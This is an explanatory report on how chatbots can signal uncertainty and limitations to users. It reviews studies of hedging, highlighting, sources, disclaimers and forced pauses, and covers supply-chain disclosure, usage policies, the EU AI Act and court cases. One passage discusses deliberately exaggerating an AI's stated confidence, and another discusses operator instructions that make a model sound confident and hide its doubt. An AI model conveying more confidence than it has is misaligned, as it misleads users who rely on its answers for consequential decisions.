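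The charity could then replace the model's "possibly" with a word or number that its tenants would understand correctly. However, Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase varies from one set of questions to another, so the charity would probably have to estimate that confidence from housing questions.

Ulmer and colleagues warn that a machine's percentage can suggest more precision than it has. People tend to read a round number like 70% as approximate and one like 72% as exact, so a chatbot that bases its estimate on ten samples should probably say "about 70%".

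### The costs of hedging

The main drawback of hedging is under-reliance. Fregosi's participants rejected correct advice when the AI had low confidence in it, and a chatbot that is usually right will mostly hedge correct answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong. It hedges 100 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, which would be very good at catching errors. A user who rejects every hedged answer avoids those 15 wrong answers but also rejects 85 correct ones.

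Checking a hedged answer is usually better than rejecting it. If the user checks the 100 hedged answers at £20 each, she spends £2,000 to catch 15 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about £133. So a hedged answer should come with a way to check it, and the user should check only when the stakes justify it. Kim's results are mildly encouraging, since people searched more after a first-person hedge.

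A hedge on every answer is much less useful. If the chatbot hedges all 1,000, a user who checks every hedged answer spends £20,000 to catch 20 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than £1,000. The user could have made the same decision without hedges if someone had told them that the chatbot is right 98% of the time. Hedging every answer may also change how people interpret the hedges. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges thought it had been unable to answer that particular question. A few thought the purpose was to avoid blame or appear more human. In that experiment, the AI hedged only half its answers. If it hedged all of them, people would have no good reason to conclude that one question was harder than another, and the cynical explanations would look more plausible.

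The third disadvantage is for the provider, because people prefer firm answers. Fregosi's participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice, by 2.48 to 1.87 on a four-point scale. Their ratings depended much less on whether the label suited the advice, averaging 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. One of Kim's participants found the hedging system "very non-committal" and said they couldn't trust it. Training a model on such reactions will tend to remove its hedges, but a provider that keeps them may lose users to a rival whose answers sound more certain.

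But these ratings come from people who had used the system for only one session. If trust in machines works like trust in people, a chatbot that sounds certain will lose more trust than one that hedges when users discover its errors. If users rarely discover them, this gives companies little commercial reason to hedge. Stating uncertainty impersonally may deter fewer users, since it had no measurable effect on people's willingness to use Kim's system.

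Fregosi and colleagues discuss work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can sometimes make people more accurate, because people do not use probabilities well. For example, if users reject good advice when the stated confidence is 70%, showing them 85% might lead to better choices. This could work where the AI is much better than its users and all mistakes are about equally harmful. It would be dangerous for the tenant, whose threshold for acting without a check is 99.6%, and a provider that did it deliberately would break Anthropic's rule against conveying more confidence than the model has.

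### Three answers for the tenant

In the earlier example, the charity's model gave a 14-day deadline in six of ten samples and a 7-day deadline in three. The chatbot could turn these results into any of the following answers.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| No hedge | "You have 14 days from the date on the notice." |
| Blanket hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems you have 14 days from the date on the notice. I can make mistakes, so please consult a professional." |
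| Specific doubt | "The deadline is probably 14 days from the date on the notice, but it may be only 7, depending on your region. Where do you live? A housing adviser can confirm the deadline on this number. Until you know, plan for 7 days." |

The unhedged answer helps her if 14 days is right, but if it is wrong, she is probably worse off than if she had never asked, as Kim's participants were. Fregosi's results suggest she would find this answer the most useful of the three.

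The blanket hedge resembles Kim's first-person wording, so it should make the tenant somewhat more likely to doubt a wrong deadline. But Kim's participants could compare hedged answers with unhedged ones, whereas a tenant who has seen the same sentence under an answer about recycling has no reason to take it more seriously under this one. The hedge also doesn't identify which part of the answer is in doubt. She might wonder whether the limit is 14 days, whether it runs from the date on the notice, or whether she can challenge the notice at all.

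The third version avoids these problems. It identifies the number of days as the uncertain part, gives the reason and offers two ways to settle it. It also gives her a safe plan in the meantime, since she loses little by preparing for 7 days if the limit turns out to be 14. Asking where she lives also fits another OpenAI guideline in thezvi's list, which is to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

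The evidence for this version is indirect. Clinicians in Jaki's study relied on an AI more appropriately when they had a moderate amount of information about its uncertainty, and Asrzad and colleagues found that the stated source of uncertainty affects how much people rely on a prediction. Neither experiment tested giving lay people a specific doubt and a phone number. The third version is also the longest, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The charity would need to test whether tenants notice the doubt and ring the adviser.

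The chatbot can write the third version only if it has some sign that the number of days is the part most likely to be wrong. Here the sign was that the ten samples gave different numbers. If all ten had given the same wrong deadline, the tenant would have received the first answer.

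## Do highlights, sources and disclaimers help users find errors?

When a model gives the same wrong deadline in every sample, rewording its answer will not expose the error, but a link to the court's website might. Operators can also colour words in the answer or add confidence labels, questions and standing notices. In experiments, links to good sources helped people reject wrong answers, although most people never opened the links. Most of the other signals changed how much people relied on the AI, or how they felt about it, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

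### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model. Half the answers were right. People could open links in the answer or search the web before choosing "yes" or "no".

One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with the model's own estimate of uncertainty for the whole answer, given as a single figure. A third saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given lower probabilities. The last group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure.

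| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |
| Diagram of arguments | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| One figure for the answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |

None of the displays reliably changed users' accuracy. Shading words made users agree with the AI nearly six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out.

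Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading some words reassures people about the unshaded ones. In "You have 14 days from the date on the notice", perhaps only "14" would be red, because the other words are easy to predict. The tenant might then assume the rest is correct, including that the period starts on the date on the notice. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

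People who saw the diagram, by contrast, checked less than people who saw no marks, even though they were less sure of their own answers. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers think people treated studying the diagram as checking. But the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the uncertainty figures. The tenant could weigh "the regional rules give 14 days" against "some tenancies have shorter limits" without learning whether the model had the right region.

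Less checking did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking helped little. One participant reported checking answers carefully but still got half of them wrong. The three displays also differed in design and in how the researchers obtained the figures, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences.

Highlighting uncertain words can also reduce reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimate the number of items in two glass jars. People answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, some with a disclaimer, and some without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning. These are the results for logic questions where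 a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed it when it was right | Did not follow it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could be chance, and they rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. The results may differ from those of the medical experiment because of when people saw the AI's answer. Someone who has already chosen an answer can treat red words as a reason to keep it, whereas Villavicencio's participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Highlighting didn't reliably help people tell right answers from wrong ones in either experiment.

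### Confidence labels

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) tested simpler signals. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low confidence.

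People rated even answers marked as low confidence as fairly accurate, at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for answers marked as high confidence. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected trust, while the answer's correctness had a very large effect.

These are ratings of a screenshot, so they do not show whether a low-confidence label would prompt someone with a real prescription to call a pharmacist.

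The labels may have little effect partly because people disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. These users understood the number in a confidence percentage but, as with "a 30% chance of rain", not what it was a percentage of. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

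Users seem to prefer other evidence to a chatbot's stated confidence. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, the most common ways to check an answer were looking online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was came among the least common.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI answered half of the questions correctly, and each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

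| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they made people agree more often when the AI was right and less often when it was wrong.

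Sources probably help users find errors because they give them something to check the answer against. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A chatbot's explanation of an eviction deadline doesn't make the deadline easier to check, because the tenant would still have to look up the rule.

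Sources without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers. On these figures, though, people would get more questions right with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they would get about 71% of questions right with sources alone and 77% with an explanation as well. A chatbot that is usually right should therefore probably provide both, at least where all mistakes are equally serious.

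Each person had four questions with sources, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on sources for all four questions. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked usually got the answer wrong too, but they were right more often (37% of the time) than people who had sources and did not click (24%). The people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways.

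When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although 68% of those answers were wrong. Several people wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could increase trust without helping anyone check the answer.

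A chatbot could make sources easier to use by quoting the relevant passage beside the claim, which Warren's interviewees preferred to a plain link. This would lower *c*, the time and effort a check takes. Reading one sentence from the court's website takes a few seconds, while calling a housing adviser takes an hour, so checking would be worth the tenant's time even when little is at stake. The chatbot must copy the passage from the website, because a quotation the model writes from memory could contain the same error as its answer.

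Contradictions are another sign of error, and readers can sometimes spot them without checking other sources. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, while none of the explanations for right answers did. For example, one explanation gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but listed the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

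A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, whereas an improbable word does not. If the chatbot tells the tenant that she has 14 days from 3 March and must therefore apply by 10 March, she can see that something is wrong without knowing any law. Software could look for and highlight such conflicts, as Kim and colleagues suggest. But most of the wrong answers in the experiment were consistent. Only three questions had contradictions, so some of the difference in agreement may come from those particular questions.

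### Questions before the answer

A chatbot can ask for missing facts before it answers, as in the earlier example where it asked the tenant where she lives. This may improve the answer but make users examine it less carefully.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people in *Is That Clear?* (November 2026). Each person considered three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, with a list of requirements on the screen. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three responses, two of which broke one requirement each, for example by allowing two weeks to install a lock that had to be ready in one. People could find every mistake by comparing the responses with the list.

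| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant but did not trust it more in general. They accepted more of the correct responses, which was partly reasonable because the assistant had matched those responses to their stated preferences. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts they had been asked about, accepting 60% of responses with such mistakes, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

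So if the chatbot asks the tenant for her region and then gives the wrong region's deadline, she may be less likely to doubt the deadline than if it had never asked. The question is still worth asking when the deadline depends on the region. The chatbot could reduce the risk by showing how it used her reply, for example by naming the region and quoting that region's rule.

Zheng and colleagues also asked people afterwards whether they had noticed each mistake. People who remembered noticing it accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who only suspected a problem accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who noticed nothing (92%). Such memories are unreliable, but the results suggest that vague suspicion rarely changes what people do. A signal that makes the tenant uneasy may achieve little unless it also shows her what to check.

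### Telling users what the system does well

Users may also need to know when their own judgement is better than the AI's. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025, Freie Universität Berlin) compared AI recommendations alone, with a display of the model's uncertainty, and with both that display and guidance on what people and the AI can each do. The uncertainty display alone improved neither decisions nor people's understanding of the AI. Adding the guidance made people better at relying on themselves when they should and somewhat improved overall performance.

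In such guidance, the charity might tell tenants that the chatbot explains legal terms well but often confuses regional deadlines, and that they should trust the dates on their own papers over the chatbot's summary. Unlike a general warning, this distinguishes the kinds of answer that are more reliable from those that are less so. To write it, the charity would have to know where the chatbot fails.

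The guidance would probably help most with facts the tenant already knows, such as the date of the notice. She can't correct mistakes about the law, so for a legal deadline the guidance would have to refer her to someone who knows it.

### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots display a disclaimer, such as a line saying that the system can make mistakes. A disclaimer takes little effort to add or read, and some evidence suggests it can help. For the law-school questions, Bo and colleagues added a sentence to every answer reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. People then followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, as the table of their results shows. Of the three signals, only the disclaimer reliably improved the balance between the two.

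However, that result could easily be chance. The disclaimer did not reliably improve this balance when people estimated the contents of jars, or reliably raise final accuracy on the logic questions. Of the 12 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, only this one was statistically significant, at *p* = 0.04. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas regular chatbot users see one every day.

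Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer with repeated use, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from chatbots. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested a disclaimer in different positions with 52 people and reported signs that participants overlooked banners at the top. On answers about AI, people rated the banner's influence on them at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The difference is negligible, and these ratings are not useful because people also reported being influenced by a disclaimer they never saw. Some participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and therefore more believable, which would be a serious drawback if common.

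Even a new and noticeable warning may fail, as the icon did in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

Companies keep notices on their websites and apps, but models have largely stopped putting medical disclaimers in their answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

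The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count "consult your physician", so models may still have told many people to see a doctor. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be very dangerous. The absence of a disclaimer was therefore weak evidence that an answer was safe to follow.

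Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The adaptation matters more than the presence of a disclaimer, because a notice that never varies cannot tell users which answers to check. The rule for updating on a notice is

odds of being right, given the notice = odds before × P(notice if right) / P(notice if wrong).

If the notice appears on every answer, like the blanket hedge in the earlier example, its probability is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't change the odds that the answer is wrong. At most, it can correct a user who thinks the chatbot never errs.

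Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a notice appears on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Before the user looks for a notice, the odds of an answer being right are 9 to 1. With a notice, they fall to 9 × 0.1/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance of being right. Without one, the chance rises to about 95%. If a mistake costs £300 and a check costs £20, the user should skip the check only when the answer has more than about a 93% chance of being right. She should therefore check answers with a notice and accept those without one. If every answer had the notice, the chance would stay at 90% and she would have to check them all.

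For the eviction deadline, even 95% is below the tenant's threshold of 99.6%, so the absence of a warning should not reassure her. The charity could add a separate notice to every answer about a legal deadline, telling tenants to confirm it with an adviser. That notice would depend on the stakes rather than the chance of error, so the charity could write it without knowing the model's confidence. A general disclaimer may still serve a company's legal interests, whether or not it helps users.

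### Forced pauses

Users can ignore a notice, but an operator can also use measures that make them stop and think, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. These come from fields such as medicine and aviation. As examples from these fields, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis.

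Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar. Some immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, in some cases with its confidence. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

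The three forced pauses together reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, though people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The pauses probably worked because people usually judge an AI by a general impression of its competence rather than by examining each explanation. Someone who has already chosen to replace the rice has a reason to look closely when the AI suggests replacing the sauce.

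People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs require effort on every question, including those the AI gets right. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a 30-second wait on each answer adds 25 minutes over 50 questions, for a chance to catch one error. At the tenant's £20 an hour, that time is worth about £8. The wait would be well worth it if the error concerned her eviction but not if all 50 questions were about recycling, so an operator should reserve forced pauses for high-stakes questions.

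People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the pauses than those who don't, so forced pauses may be least useful to users who are least inclined to check.

Bo and colleagues tested another way of forcing people to put in effort, by leaving the final answer out of the advice. On the logic questions, this made people better at resisting wrong advice. On the jar questions, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the full answer. Many also ignored useful advice, perhaps because using it took too much work.

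Requiring the tenant to give her own answer first would probably help her less than it helped people looking at meals, because she could only guess at the deadline, and a guess would give her little reason to doubt "14 days". A better pause would give her something to check. Before showing the deadline, the chatbot could ask her to enter the date and the type of tenancy from her papers, then show the court's rule so she can compare it with the chatbot's answer. Zheng's results suggest that entering those details could make her less careful, so the charity would need to test whether the comparison makes up for that.

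## How can a provider tell the businesses that use its model where it fails?

The charity can warn tenants about specific weaknesses only if it knows which questions its chatbot gets wrong. The provider is often the first to find out, because it tests the model before release. It could summarise the results on one page, with error rates for each type of question, the cases a person should handle and the wording to show users. But interviews with people who build and buy AI systems suggest that such information often isn't passed on, and neither the main providers' usage policies nor EU law would ensure that it reaches the tenant.

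### Following one weakness to the tenant's screen

Suppose the provider tests its model on 2,000 legal questions. The model correctly answers only 60 of the 100 questions about deadlines that differ between regions, but 95% of the other 1,900. Its published overall score is 93%. It would have scored 95% if it had handled regional deadlines as well as everything else, so this serious weakness lowers the score by less than two points.

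| Where | What it contains | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own results | 40 of 100 regional deadlines wrong | Nothing |
| Published test report | 93% right on legal questions | The weak category |
| Developer documentation | "The model can make mistakes" | The error rate |
| Usage policy | "Have a qualified person review legal advice" | The reason |
| Charity's instructions to the model | "Answer in one sentence and sound confident" | The model's own doubt |
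| Chat window | "You have 14 days", above a standing disclaimer | Any sign that this answer is risky |

Sometimes the provider has no result to pass on because nobody measured the weakness. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who publish generative models on open platforms. One did not test his model for hallucination because he rarely saw companies use such tests. Another preferred to evaluate whatever was easiest to quantify. A third thought his startup could measure hallucination, but it prioritized efficiency because that was what it marketed. One developer replied "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses" when the researchers asked why he had not described his model's limitations in detail.

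Without measurements, developers resort to general warnings. One academic team could only write that models like theirs are prone to hallucination and that users should not rely on them. Another team pasted the same disclaimer into every model's documentation to make clear that it accepted no liability. Such warnings apply to any language model, so the charity would learn nothing from them about deadlines.

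Only two of the study's 17 developers worked on foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. People who volunteer for a study of documentation also probably care about it more than most. Large commercial providers have more staff for testing, and Tang and colleagues found that developers with specialist support could describe risks in much more detail. The study therefore explains how a weakness can go unrecorded, but not how often this happens at a company like OpenAI or Google.

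The charity can also remove information through its instructions to the model. Without those instructions, the model might write "The deadline is probably 14 days, but it may be only 7 in some regions." If the charity tells it to use one sentence and sound confident, it will probably write "You have 14 days." OpenAI lets developers override its guideline on expressing uncertainty, so such instructions need no special permission.

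The charity may have good reasons for wanting short answers. Many tenants read them on a phone, and a long explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. But the charity could tell the model to keep explanations short and always state any uncertainty about a date, a fee or a deadline.

The interface is the last place where information about an answer's reliability gets lost. The charity's web designer may hide the sources behind an icon, or a text-message version may cut off the second sentence. If the model returns a confidence score separately from its answer, tenants will see it only if someone designs a place for it.

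### Why people in the chain don't pass it on

For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations, including two model suppliers and several banks, insurers and other firms that used such models. Some supply chains involved more than five organisations and at least 20 people.

A customer-service agent at one supplier said that someone should have explained the model's limits to the testers in an early-access programme, but the supplier had no time and trusted its customers to do it. A product manager said colleagues assumed that a problem was "someone else's problem down the line", so nobody ever dealt with it. But seven employees of customer firms said they trusted their suppliers to understand and communicate the limits. Customer firms also trusted their own end users, who had the least information,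 not to over-rely on the system.

Commercial pressure made this worse. A governance officer at a supplier said the company had to convince customers that it understood and controlled generative AI, or they would go to a competitor. Two participants thought the need to win trust or protect trade secrets could lead suppliers to give misleading signs of trustworthiness.

Balayn and colleagues studied firms in highly regulated sectors and interviewed no foundation model developers. A small charity probably has less contact with its supplier than a bank does, so it may hear even less about the model's limits.

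Operators often don't study the documents they already have, so better documents would not be enough. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers who build software on other people's models and surveyed 86 more. Survey respondents rated poor documentation and staff shortages as their biggest difficulties, at 4.26 out of 5 each. Yet only five of the 16 interviewees described looking into a model's known risks before adopting it, and eight trusted the suppliers of their models or data to have taken care of safety. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) similarly argues that engineers easily assume a large company's model "works", much as they would with a database.

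Developers may also underestimate what users will do with their software. Gao and colleagues sorted 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents and found that 30.9% involved irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance. The surveyed developers rated such use the least important of eight concerns, though still 4.21 out of 5. The 30.9% doesn't measure how often over-reliance causes harm, because the category also includes uses the software was never meant for, and most harm never reaches a public database.

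A standard form can make suppliers answer the right questions, but not necessarily in useful detail. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments send to companies selling them AI. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Governments wanted evidence for judging risks, but companies often treated the form as marketing or a formality. Many answers lacked detail about testing. Companies fill in the form voluntarily, and their answers are often public, so competitors and anyone thinking of suing them can read a frank answer.

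Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such forms work better as the start of a conversation, backed by independent testing, than as an assessment. A provider that sent a limitation notice only to its customers would avoid some of the publicity problem, but not the legal one.

### What providers require of operators

Current usage policies are stricter about who checks the advice than about what the user is told. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" recommendations, which include advising someone on their legal rights, diagnosing a condition and recommending a dose. Someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one, must review the advice and be able to change it before the person receives it. The operator must also tell the person that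 AI helped to produce the advice.

"You have 14 days from the date on the notice" is advice about the tenant's own case, so a housing adviser would have to review it first. The review would probably catch the error, but it would also remove much of the benefit of having a chatbot that answers while the advice line is closed.

The charity could avoid the review by having the chatbot give general information instead. Anthropic exempts explanations of what a law says, provided they don't apply it to a person's circumstances. "Tenants have 14 days to challenge an eviction notice" might qualify. But a tenant who has received a notice will apply that sentence to herself, and if the limit in her region is seven days, she will still miss the deadline.

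Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* describes an earlier version that limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs. The current version also covers decisions about people. If the landlord used Claude to decide whether to start the eviction, he would need a qualified person to review the decision and would have to tell the tenant that AI was involved.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, instead prohibit operators from offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also require human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, law and medicine. Whether the first rule covers the charity depends on local licensing law. In England, people can give most kinds of legal advice without a licence, so the rule might not cover a tenancy chatbot there,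 although it would in an American state where only lawyers may give legal advice.

Neither policy requires the charity to tell tenants how often the chatbot is wrong or on which questions. Under Anthropic's policy, a consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, but the operator does not have to name the model. A tenant may therefore be unable to look up the provider's test results, even if those results list the weakness.

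The policies also protect the providers. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's commentary on the October 2025 version, describes the changes as an attempt to limit liability and notes that people could still ask OpenAI's tools for legal and medical advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. Still, a review requirement would protect tenants if operators followed it. Enforcing it is difficult because a provider can detect that a chatbot is giving legal advice but has little way to tell whether an adviser read it first.

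### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a limitation notice, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give deployers instructions that include its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

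These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the rules for high-risk systems won't cover most everyday chatbots. A system that helps a judge interpret the law is high-risk, but a chatbot that tells a tenant her deadline for going to court is not. A general assistant that answers a question about a rash is also not covered, unless its maker intends it for medical use and it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. Makers of ordinary chatbots must make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure doesn't cover how accurate the AI is.

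Where Articles 13 and 14 do apply, the information goes to the deployer and its oversight staff, not to the person affected by the output. Smaller companies may also struggle to get it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. The company that builds the final system is responsible for complying but needs technical information from the provider of the underlying model. Without it, the deployer may be unable to oversee the system properly, and job applicants bear the consequences.

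Article 53 could also help the charity, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum contents for this documentation include intended tasks, technical formats and training data, but not error rates. Most open-source models are exempt from the requirement. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems built from several companies' parts, argues that without rules for passing information down the supply chain, companies at the lower end are poorly equipped to examine the problems they inherit.

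### Wrong answers in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, and linked to a page with the real rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that he could have read the linked page. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot said, and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site less than another.

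In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. OpenAI won, partly because the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, or that he was harmed, since Riehl never published the claim.

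Riehl had material from the lawsuit and soon found that the accusation was false, but the tenant has no copy of the regional rules and may not know that they differ. A court might still decide that a reasonable person would have understood the line "AI can make mistakes" under her answer.

These cases involve different areas of law, and neither decision binds courts elsewhere. Other courts may treat false statements more strictly. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had generated a false statement about how a campaign group was funded.

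A disclaimer can therefore protect a company without informing the user. The Georgia court considered how a reasonable reader would understand the warnings, while experiments measure what readers actually do. If 1,000 tenants see "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, the company can show that it warned them all, but the same warning on every answer can't help any of them spot a wrong deadline.

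### A limitation notice for the charity

The provider can tell the charity that its model confuses rules that vary by region. But the provider doesn't know what tenants ask or how the charity has changed the model's behaviour, so the charity also needs to test the finished chatbot and should ask the provider for help. One developer in the study by Tang and colleagues tested models far more thoroughly when it knew how a customer would use them than when it released them openly.

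The example notice below uses invented figures. It assumes that two housing advisers marked the chatbot's answers to 800 real questions from tenants, and that the charity will repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

| Type of question | Wrong answers | What the chatbot does | Wording for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a legal term | 4 of 200 | Answers | None needed |
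| Which form to use | 12 of 200 | Answers and links to the official page | "About 6 in 100 of our answers about forms are wrong. Check the official page before you send yours." |
| Repairs and deposits | 20 of 200 | Answers and quotes the rule | "About 1 in 10 of our answers about repairs and deposits is wrong. Compare this one with the rule below before you spend money." |
| Deadlines that are the same everywhere | 6 of 100 | Quotes the rule and gives an adviser's number | "About 6 in 100 of our answers about these deadlines are wrong. Confirm yours with an adviser." |
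| Deadlines that differ by region | 32 of 100 | Gives no personal deadline and passes the case to an adviser | "This chatbot often gets these deadlines wrong. Call an adviser today. If the line is closed, plan for 7 days, the shortest limit in any region." |

Pass these cases to a person, whatever the question:

- The tenant has an eviction notice or a court date.
- Her papers contradict the chatbot's answer.
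- She plans to leave her home or stop paying rent because of an answer.

Report these signs of failure to the provider, with the model version, the question, the answer and the correct rule, but without the tenant's personal details:

- The chatbot gives a regional deadline without asking for the region.
- It gives different deadlines for the same facts.
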